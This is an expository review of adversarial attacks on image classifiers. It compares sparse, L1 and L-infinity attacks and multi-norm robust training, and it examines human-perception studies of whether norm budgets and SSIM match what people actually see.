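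An early mistake in a step-by-step search can lead to a poor final set of pixels. To avoid this, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, designed CornerSearch, which first tries changing each pixel on its own to each of eight extreme colours (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow). A 32 by 32 picture requires 8,192 trial images. If none of them changes the label, the attack ranks the trials by how far they moved the model towards a wrong answer. It then combines changes picked at random from the top 100, with the first 199 times as likely to be picked as the hundredth. It tries 1,000 pairs of pixels for each label, then 1,000 sets of three, and so on up to 50 pixels.

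Croce and Hein compared it with earlier attacks, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The earlier attacks included SparseFool, which minimises L1 as a substitute for L0, and the Pointwise Attack, which starts from a successful attack and undoes changes.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success, MNIST | Median pixels, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Median pixels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
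| JSMA | yes | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner | yes | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | yes | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise Attack | no | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | no | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

On the same CIFAR-10 network, JSMA had to change a median of 47 pixels to cause a misclassification, while CornerSearch had to change two. The measured L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, can therefore depend as much on the attack's search method as on the model. A large L0 distance is weak evidence of robustness unless the search was good.

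The exhaustive first stage becomes slow as images grow. On 89 photographs of 50,176 pixels each, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it failed on about 7% of the photographs and took roughly 55 times as long. Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to L0 by keeping only the $k$ most-changed pixels after each step. This is much faster, but the attacker has to fix $k$ in advance, and with a limit of 100 pixels it succeeded on 39.3% of the photographs, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch. Duhme and colleagues review newer sparse attacks, including one that replaces the count of changed pixels with smoother approximations suited to gradients and another that changes pixels in groups.

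### A cap on each changed pixel

L0 places no limit on the colour of a changed pixel, so the few changed pixels usually stand out. SparseFool had already added a cap that was the same for every pixel. The trouble with a uniform cap is that it has to be very tight to hide a change in a clear sky, and this makes it needlessly strict in a patch of leaves. Croce and Hein made the cap depend on the pixel's surroundings:

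$$x'_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i| \leq \kappa$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of colour $j$ at pixel $i$. The attacker chooses one number $\lambda_i$ per pixel, so the three colours move together and the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker without changing hue. The factor $\sigma_{ij}$ measures local variation. It is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations, one taken over $x_{ij}$ and its two horizontal neighbours and the other over $x_{ij}$ and its two vertical neighbours.

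If a pixel matches its horizontal neighbours or its vertical neighbours, $\sigma$ is zero and the attacker can't change it. This protects flat areas and straight horizontal or vertical edges. A value of 0.5 whose neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6 in both directions could change by about 0.06, or about 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, at $\kappa = 0.4$, the setting Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10.

The cap makes the attack much weaker. Changing 10 pixels without the cap cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 88% to 2.2%, while changing 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, with the cap left accuracy at 27.6%. Croce and Hein describe the capped changes as almost impossible to perceive, but they support this with example images and did not test whether people notice the changes.

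### Do L1 and L-infinity attacks overlap?

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked ordinary networks on four datasets and checked whether attacks found under one norm also fell within the budget of another. None of the L1 attacks fell within the L-infinity budget, and vice versa.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 the budgets were 2 in L1 and 2/255 in L-infinity. An L-infinity attack that changes all 3,072 values by 2/255 has an L1 size of 24.1, twelve times the L1 budget. An L1 attack that uses its full budget can stay within the L-infinity budget only by spreading the change over at least 255 values, and the L1 budget does not favor spreading it.

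The two sets of permitted perturbations overlap. For example, changing 100 values by 2/255 each satisfies both limits. The zeros cover only the attacks that the algorithms found, so successful attacks may still exist inside the overlap.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) suggests that L1 attacks can often succeed without large changes to any one value, at least on undefended networks. The researchers fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, then capped the change to each value, tightening the cap in stages from 64/255 to 2/255. They tested three L1 attacks, including SLIDE, on six combinations of dataset and undefended network, for 18 cases in total. For each case, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

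All 18 attacks could keep at least 95% of their success with a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any value. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change to any value fell by 80%. The 97% is partly a result of selecting only caps that met the 95% threshold, so the caps are more informative. One attack on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 still succeeded on 85.0% of images, down from 89.0%, when it could change no value by more than 4/255. On CIFAR-100, another network misclassified 98% of images when the attack was limited to both an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 2/255.

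To check that the capped attacks weren't simply smaller, Shirian and colleagues also reran the uncapped attack at the exact L1 size of each successful capped attack. On ImageNet, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They estimated how many values the change was spread across with the ratio $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals the number of changed values if all the changes are the same size. With the cap, this estimate rose from 215 to about 1,770.

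An L1 attack succeeds more often when it searches within the cap from the start than when its finished result is clipped. With clipping at 16/255, one method succeeded 46.7% of the time and another 3.8%, but both reached about 92% when they searched within the cap. In one case, adding a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate against an ImageNet transformer from 63.5% to 78.8%. A cap only removes options, so a perfect search could never do better with one. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed perturbations that its budget allowed, and its success rate understated how vulnerable the model was.

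The more even perturbations also scored better on LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of the difference between images. For the ResNet-50 attack with a cap of 4/255, the median distance fell by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. Shirian and colleagues say these computed distances do not show that people would fail to notice the changes.

Results were less consistent for networks trained against L-infinity attacks. One of the L1 attacks needed changes larger than 64/255 to keep 95% of its success on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plausibly because these networks already resist small changes, so an L1 attacker gains more from large ones.

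### Robustness that does not carry over

A well-known early test of this weakness used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack, which combines L1 and L2 by minimising

$$c \cdot f(x', t) + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

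where $f$ is a loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label $t$, $c$ sets the weight of that loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of L1. With $\beta = 0$ it is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Sharma and Chen built their examples on three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one. At the best setting for each goal, the examples produced a chosen wrong label in 98.5% of cases and some wrong label in 99.8%.

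These perturbations were far outside the defence's budget, so the attack did not disprove the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The largest change to any pixel in an image averaged about 1.0, the difference between black and white. Sharma and Chen questioned whether L-infinity is a sensible measure of visual distortion. Projected gradient descent needed an L-infinity budget of 0.8 to reach a 99.9% success rate, and its perturbations had an average L2 size of 13.3. A slightly less confident version of the elastic-net attack reached 99.6% with an average L2 size of 5.8.

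But 5.8 is not small for MNIST. The closest pair of digits from different classes that Goodfellow found was 2.83 apart in L2 and 19.9 in L1, while the elastic-net perturbations averaged 57.7 in L1. A limit that large can't guarantee that a digit keeps its label, so the argument depends on how the altered digits look. A milder version of the attack, with an average L1 size of 19.2, succeeded 39.9% of the time.

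Raising the L-infinity budget in training didn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen repeated the training with budgets of 0.4 or more, accuracy on ordinary digits fell to about 11%, roughly what a network would get by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh made the comparison fairer by fixing a budget in each norm before they trained or attacked any network. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits that each network classified correctly. The last column counts only digits that the network classified correctly under every attack.

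| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Robustness carries over fairly well between L1 and L2, but hardly at all between either of them and L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, robustness to L1 attacks carried over to L-infinity attacks, but not the reverse. A network trained against L1 changes of up to 7.84 kept 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, while one trained against those L-infinity attacks kept only 16.4% under L1 attacks.

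The effect of L-infinity training on accuracy under L0 attacks also depended on the dataset. Croce and Hein found that it reduced an MNIST network's accuracy under a 15-pixel CornerSearch attack from 9.2% to zero. On CIFAR-10, with 10 changed pixels, it raised accuracy from 2.2% to 10.8%. A network trained against L0 attacks reached 46.0%.

Testing with L2 projected gradient descent alone would have missed the failure in the table's second row. Under that attack, the L-infinity network appeared to keep 78.1% accuracy, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answers, cut this to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the network's first layer, where the dominant filters respond only to values above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attack within 0.3 can't activate these filters. An L1 or L2 attack can activate them by brightening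 a few pixels past the threshold. However, the filters' gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so a gradient-based attack has almost no information about which pixels to brighten, a problem called gradient masking.

### A task where no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that L1 and L-infinity robustness can be incompatible. In their artificial task, each input has a label of +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. There are also $d$ weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label.

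Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.02. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all the weak features has the right sign about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift every weak feature so that their sum indicates the wrong label, but can barely move the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 200, by at most 2.

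Now take an input labelled +1 and apply the L-infinity attack. The strong feature still favours +1 and the weak features favour −1. Then take an input labelled −1 and apply the L1 attack. Again the strong feature favours +1 and the weak ones favour −1. The two altered inputs have exactly the same probability distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often on both, and that answer is right for the first and wrong for the second. The same holds with the signs reversed, which gives

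$$\text{accuracy under L-infinity} + \text{accuracy under L1} = 1$$

The average is 50%, no better than chance. Using the strong feature protects against L-infinity attacks and using the weak ones protects against L1 attacks, but no combination protects against both.

The proof depends on budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that real data are much more complicated, so the theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

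### Training against several norms

One remedy is to train on all the attacks. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one adversarial example per norm and trained on whichever gave the highest loss. If the norms did not conflict, one MNIST network could in principle match the best single-norm network in every column of the table and resist all three attacks on 71.8% of digits. The jointly trained network resisted all three on 52.4%, partly because it learned the same thresholds and so masked its gradients during training. The shortfall was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under L1 and L-infinity attacks was 61.1%, compared with a possible 66.2%.

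Even that score assumes the attacker picks one norm per image. When the attacker could combine a partial L1 change with a partial L-infinity change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, for a network trained against both.

Croce and Hein trained networks so that they could prove resistance to L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together. On CIFAR-10, they proved it for 35.4% of the images tested, with budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255 respectively. The network's accuracy without any attack was only 53.0%.

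*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced a training method called MSD, which uses one attack for all the norms instead of a separate attack for each. At every stage, the attack compares the possible steps under each norm and takes the most damaging one.

New methods are still compared with MSD. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses between them for each image. On CIFAR-100 it correctly classified 18.23% of images under all three of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, compared with 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for another method, ERMC. Its accuracy under L1 attacks alone was 28.40%, so about a third of the images that survived L1 failed under at least one of the other norms. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, its accuracy was 73.58% without attack. Against all three attacks it scored 39.65% and MSD scored 35.84%.

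Combined accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on three budgets, one for each norm. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, claims the best combined accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Both sets allow 12 in L1. The first allows 0.5 in L2 and 2/255 in L-infinity, and the second allows 1.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity.

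## Do the norms match what people see in images?

The norms match what people see only roughly. People notice some changes well inside the usual budgets and miss others far outside them. L2 ranks similar kinds of noise by visibility reasonably well, but barely visible changes vary in size under every norm that researchers have tested on people.

### Two tests for a budget

Suppose a researcher wants a budget to contain exactly those images that look the same as the original. Sharif and colleagues split this into two conditions:

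$$\text{Sufficient:} \quad D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks the same as } x$$

$$\text{Necessary:} \quad x' \text{ looks the same as } x \;\Rightarrow\; D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

Finding one value of $\varepsilon$ that meets both conditions is difficult, although either is easy to meet alone. A budget of zero is sufficient because it allows only the original image, and a budget equal to the metric's maximum is necessary because it excludes no image.

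If a budget isn't sufficient for similarity, it includes images that people see as something else, and a defender who trains on those images may teach the model answers that people would call wrong. If a budget isn't necessary for similarity, it excludes some images that look like the original, so attackers who keep to the budget never search those images and defenders never train on them.

Sharif and colleagues point out that combining two metrics doesn't automatically help. Requiring images to pass both metrics still excludes any lookalikes that one of them rejects, and accepting images that pass either metric still admits any different-looking images that one of them accepts.

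### Small shifts, large distances

Slightly rotating or shifting a picture is enough to break the second condition. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from Engstrom and colleagues, both 32 by 32 colour images. After a small rotation and shift, a network labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, although people would still see a dog and a horse.

| Norm | Distance from the original | Largest possible distance |
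|---|---|---|
| L0 (values) | at least 3,010 | 3,072 |
| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L-infinity | at least 0.87 | 1 |

An L2 distance of 15.83 is more than 30 times RobustBench's budget of 0.5. Noise that changed every value in the image by 73/255 would produce about the same L2 distance.

The distances are so large because a norm compares the two images position by position. When an object moves by one pixel, every pixel along its edges takes on the value of a neighbour, and each counts as a change. Black and white stripes one pixel wide are an extreme case. Shifting them by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so every norm reaches its maximum, but the picture still shows the same stripes.

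According to Sharif and colleagues, the best defences of the time against norm-limited attacks failed against rotated and shifted images.

These examples depend on a fairly loose meaning of "looks the same". The rotated picture keeps its label and looks ordinary, but someone who flicked between it and the original would see the horse move.

### Equal distances, different answers

Sharif and colleagues tested the first condition with three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant saw 25 pictures of one kind, chose the best of ten labels for each picture, and rated their confidence from one to five. Participants were never asked to compare two images. Because the pictures were tiny, the researchers showed each one at its original size and at two and four times that size.

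Each study had three groups. One saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only the network, and the third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but altered to mislead people too. The networks were the two that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. The researchers made the second group of images with JSMA, the saliency-map attack, which succeeded on 68 of the digits and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in photo-editing software, watching the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

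The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the L2 distance fixed at 6 and the L-infinity distance at 0.1. The researchers steered the attack using SSIM, a similarity score meant to agree with human judgement, aiming for a high SSIM for the second group and a low SSIM for the third.

| Norm and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
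| L0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the average share of images that participants labelled correctly. The three studies had 201, 99 and 99 participants, which add up to the 399 reported in the full paper, but the conference abstract by Sharif and colleagues gives 299.

At each distance, people's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the images. Participants confidently saw a different digit in the hand-edited images, with an average confidence of 4.19, compared with 4.47 in the most confident group. On the misleading CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many of those pictures had become hard to recognise as anything.

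The two CIFAR-10 studies also give some evidence that L2 doesn't correctly rank changes to images by how much they affect what people see. In the L-infinity study, each of an image's 3,072 values changed by at most 0.1, so the L2 distance from the original was at most 5.54. The misleading images in that study were therefore closer to their originals in L2 than those in the L2 study, but people labelled fewer of them correctly (36% against 57%). The comparison is rough, because the images, participants and attack methods all differed.

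The main weakness of these two studies is that their budgets are large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's budget. Sharif and colleagues chose it by trial because they found no published limit for what people can't see. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the common 8/255, although Goodfellow and colleagues had used it on CIFAR-10. At 0.1, even the attack designed to preserve the image's appearance cut accuracy by 12 percentage points. The studies therefore show that budgets this large are not sufficient, but they don't establish whether 8/255 is. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might be sufficient, but add that attacks might then fail to find adversarial examples.

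The L0 result doesn't have this problem, because JSMA normally changes about as many pixels. The result also fits Goodfellow's table of digits, where a 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels. A budget of 32 pixels would therefore allow an image halfway between them.

Sharif and colleagues also stress that their result doesn't imply that people can see the changes in earlier adversarial examples. An attack may happen to produce images that people can't tell from the originals, even if its perturbation budget allows much more noticeable changes.

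### The smallest change people notice

People can see that a photograph has changed long before they misidentify its subject. Sen and colleagues therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing.

They tested a generous version of the claim that norms match perception, in which the same value of $p$ works for every image but each image can have its own threshold. An average observer would notice a change if its $p$-norm reached the image's threshold and miss it otherwise. If this were true, all just-noticeable changes to an image would have the same $p$-norm.

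The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 299 by 299 pixels and therefore 268,203 values. For each photograph, participants used the arrow keys to increase a change one step at a time, and stopped when the picture first looked different. They could go back to the original at any point. Sen and colleagues tested ten kinds of change:

- a single red value, either at the centre or at a random position
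- 288 red values, either scattered at random or around the animal's eyes
- all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which again makes 288 values
- all three colours of a central rectangle, either 8 by 12 or 101 by 101 pixels
- every value in the image
- noise from the fast gradient sign method or from projected gradient descent.

In the first eight, each step moved every affected value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, up if it started below 128 and down otherwise. The limit was 128 steps.

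Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 42. The other 26 had failed at least one of four attention checks. In each check, a picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and an attentive person would have stopped within about two steps of that change.

The first eight kinds of change make it possible to test every $p$ at once. If a change moves $s$ values by $a$ steps each, its size is

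$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p \right)^{1/p} = a \, s^{1/p}$$

For any $p$, two changes with the same $s$ are therefore equally large only if they have the same $a$. If a norm matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same step. This prediction doesn't require knowing the right $p$ or the threshold.

On the cat, the median participant noticed 288 scattered red values at step 62, but the same number around the eyes at step 37. No choice of $p$ can account for this, because a norm doesn't depend on where the changes are, and people look at eyes. On the panda, the median step was 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 for the same number of values concentrated in 96 pixels. Both differences were well beyond what chance would explain in statistical tests.

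In another test, people noticed a change to the large rectangle on the panda image at a median of 6 steps, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Norms predict that people should notice the whole-image change at least as early, because changing more values by the same amount never makes a norm smaller. Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's border stood out against the black and white fur.

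(L0 fails for a simpler reason. It depends only on how many values change, so it can't explain why people miss a change at one strength and see it at another.)

### Misses on both sides of 8/255

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later paper by Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), compares data from the same experiment with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Both conditions fail at this budget, which is smaller than those Sharif and colleagues used.

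On the panda, people noticed noise from the fast gradient sign method at 4/255, half the budget of 8/255. On the cat, they didn't notice a change to the 8 by 12 rectangle until 35/255, more than four times the budget. Inception v3 labelled that cat "lynx" from 20/255 onwards. Changes between 20/255 and 35/255 therefore produced adversarial examples that the typical participant couldn't tell from the original, but that are outside the range covered by a defence built for 8/255. Unlike the rotated horse, these examples meet the strict meaning of "looks the same".

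Changes to single values were even harder to see. In about half of those trials, participants gave up without noticing anything at 128 steps, which is sixteen times the budget.

A separate budget for each image, which Sharif and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy, wouldn't solve this. For the same cat image, the median L-infinity threshold was 35 for the small rectangle and 12 for the large one. A budget of 12 would exclude changes that people can't see, and a budget of 35 would allow many that they can.

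The pattern of the noise matters as well as its size. The fast gradient sign method and the whole-image change each move nearly every value by an equal amount, so when their L-infinity sizes match, their sizes in every other norm are nearly equal too. On the panda, people noticed the fast gradient sign attack at an L-infinity distance of 4/255 and the whole-image change at 9.5/255. The attack adds grain across smooth areas, while the whole-image change mostly lowers the contrast.

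To measure how badly each norm fits what people see, Sen and colleagues took the just-noticeable distance for each kind of change and divided the largest by the smallest. A perfect metric would have a ratio of 1.

| Photograph | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

These scores leave out trials in which participants gave up. L1 does so badly because it adds up every change. On the panda, changing the whole image by 9.5 steps has an L1 size of about 2.5 million, while changing a single value had an L1 size of at most 128 in this experiment.

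The two rectangles on the cat help explain why L3 and L-infinity do better than L2. The large one covers 106 times as many values as the small one. Changing $s$ values by a step $a$ gives a size of $a \, s^{1/p}$, so L2 predicts that people will notice the large rectangle at a step about 10 times lower, L3 predicts 4.7 times lower and L-infinity predicts no difference. The actual ratio was 35 to 12, or 2.9. People add up changes across an image, but much less than L2 does.

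In the 2019 paper, Sen and colleagues measured fit differently, based on how much the just-noticeable distances varied across all participants and kinds of change. The 3-norm (L3) fitted best by that standard. In the 2020 scores, it is best for the macaw and the cat, while L-infinity is slightly better for the panda. But a just-noticeable change of one kind could be 11 times as large in L3 as a just-noticeable change of another kind to the same photograph. None of the other distance measures they tested fitted well either.

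Three photographs are a small sample, and the ratios depend on which changes the researchers included. Leaving out single-value changes would reduce most of the ratios. But adding more kinds of change could not lower the worst-case ratio, so the true mismatch for these photographs may well be larger.

### Ranking attacks by visibility

L2 looks much better if the test includes only ordinary attacks. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six gradient-based attacks to twelve ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people viewed the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The original was always on the left and the altered version on the right.

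The researchers then checked how well each metric predicted the average ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means that a metric ranks the images exactly as the viewers did. The typical error is in points on the five-point scale, after fitting a curve from distances to ratings.

| Norm | Rank correlation with ratings | Typical error in predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
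| L-infinity | 0.645 | 1.12 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms do not correlate with human judgement, but their results support this only for L-infinity. L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did, and SSIM scored 0.939.

The poor result for L-infinity matters because most research uses that norm, but it probably comes from comparing different attacks. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack can change a few pixel values a lot and most very little. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so it can give a faint perturbation with one sharp peak the same size as heavy noise over the whole image.

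In Sen and colleagues' data, L-infinity matched what people saw better than L2 did, while in Fezza and colleagues' data L2 did much better. The results differ mostly because the teams compared different kinds of changes. Sen and colleagues included changes to single values, rectangles and whole images, which altered anywhere from 1 to 268,203 values. Fezza and colleagues used six related attacks on the same network, with noise ranging from invisible to very annoying. Across such a wide range, a metric that mainly measures the amount of noise will rank images well. L2 can therefore be a fair guide to how visible an attack becomes as it gets stronger, but a poor guide to whether two very different changes are equally visible.

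### Four attacks with one budget

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often allows an L-infinity budget of 16/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how visible four attacks are at that budget. Ten participants each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told participants that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

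| Attack | Share of its images that participants picked | Average L2 size, scaled to image size |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |

The four percentages show that images with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in how altered they look. They are not detection rates, because all 40 images were in fact perturbed and everyone had to pick 20, so the percentages had to average 50%. They could have been the same even if all four attacks had been twice as visible.

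The L2 sizes, which come from the paper's main experiments at the same budget, explain part of the difference. The two attacks that participants picked least often also made smaller changes overall. But SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger in L2 than AnyAttack's, and participants picked its images much less often. M-Attack-V2's changes were about a fifth larger than M-Attack's, but there was no clear difference in how often participants picked their images.

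In a separate test of detection rates, participants saw 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 untouched ones in random order, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images went undetected at the larger budget, even though people were looking for perturbations.

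That figure understates how visible the attack was. At 16/255, participants called only 2% of the clean images perturbed, and they were 21 times as likely to say this about an altered image. They labelled 70% of all the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. At 8/255, they labelled about 60% correctly and called 6.9% of the clean images perturbed. Participants seem to have called an image perturbed only when they were fairly sure, which keeps the detection rate low even when some of the changes are visible.

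### How the task changes the answer

These experiments asked people to do different things, and a perturbation can pass one task and fail another. The L-infinity results for noise spread over the whole image give a rough idea of how much the task matters:

| Task | Can people see the original? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say when the picture first looks different | yes | People noticed noise on the panda at 4/255 |
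| Say whether the picture has been altered | no | People identified 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255 |
| Name what the picture shows | no | People named 79% correctly at 25.5/255, compared with 91% of unaltered images |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the images, attacks and participants differed. Their order still makes sense, since people notice a change most easily when they can see the original, and only a severe change stops them from recognizing a horse.

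Asking people to name the object tests whether a change preserves the label. If two groups give different answers for $x$ and $x'$, the images look different in a way that matters. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the images look alike, because someone can see heavy noise and still answer "horse". Sharif and colleagues' 97% for the digits altered by JSMA therefore doesn't mean the changes were invisible.

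Comparing a picture with its original tests whether the change is imperceptible in the strict sense. The test is demanding, particularly when people can watch the change grow and then undo it, as in Sen and colleagues' experiment. If attentive people miss a change under these conditions, a casual viewer probably would too. But the thresholds may be too strict for real attacks, because a human inspector may have no original to compare with, as Sen and colleagues note.

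Asking viewers whether a single picture has been altered is the test closest to the job of someone who inspects images for tampering. The results depend on what viewers expect as well as on what they see. Someone who believes that half the pictures have been altered will flag more of them than someone scrolling through holiday photographs.

Viewing time also matters. Sharif and colleagues cite a finding by Elsayed and colleagues that adversarial examples can mislead people as well as networks, though with larger perturbations than attacks normally use. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), earlier comparisons of people and models on adversarial or corrupted images generally found systematic differences, with or without a time limit.

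Dropping the norm budget doesn't make attacks harder to see. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice attacks, collected more than 30,000 ratings of images altered by "unrestricted" attacks, which don't have to stay within a small norm distance. People could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had claimed that such changes were imperceptible. Attacks that fooled models more often weren't correspondingly harder for people to notice.

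Some researchers no longer treat a norm budget as evidence that a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It states that an L-infinity limit alone doesn't measure how much an image is distorted, and it doesn't call any of its perturbations imperceptible.

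## Do perceptual metrics do better?

Perceptual metrics are better than the norms at comparing different kinds of attack, but attackers can manipulate them. These distances are designed or trained to agree with human judgements of image similarity. The widely used LPIPS metric closely matched viewers' answers in a large study of adversarial images. But it relies on a neural network, and small perturbations can distort its output just as they can change a classifier's label.

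### Comparing patches with SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is an older metric that doesn't need a neural network. It compares two images one small patch at a time, and for each pair of patches it multiplies three terms:

$$\frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma\sigma' + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma\sigma' + C_3}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is their covariance. The terms compare luminance, contrast and structure, in that order. The structure term is close to the correlation between the patches. The small constants prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches. It lies between −1 and 1, and identical images score 1.

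Unlike a norm, SSIM takes a pixel's surroundings into account. Suppose noise moves half the pixels in a patch up by 8/255 and the other half down. With the usual constants, a flat patch scores 0.48, while a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.99 if the noise is uncorrelated with the texture. Every norm assigns the same size to both changes, although the noise is easier to see on the flat patch.

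But SSIM still compares the images position by position, so it does no better than the norms when one-pixel stripes move by one pixel. Each patch keeps its average brightness and contrast but has a correlation of −1 with the original, so SSIM is almost −1, the lowest possible value.

Because SSIM averages over patches, it can also give a high score to an image whose content has changed. An edit that reduces the score to 0 in 5% of the patches and leaves the rest alone gives the image a score of 0.95, and 5% of a large photograph is enough to replace one object with another. By comparison, the adversarial images in *RAID* with a budget of 8/255 average only 0.85. SSIM can therefore reject a lookalike and accept a picture of something else, failing both conditions Sharif and colleagues set for a budget.

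### Colour differences and moved brightness

CIEDE2000 measures how different two colours look. It starts by converting each colour from red, green and blue values to lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. It then combines the three differences:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

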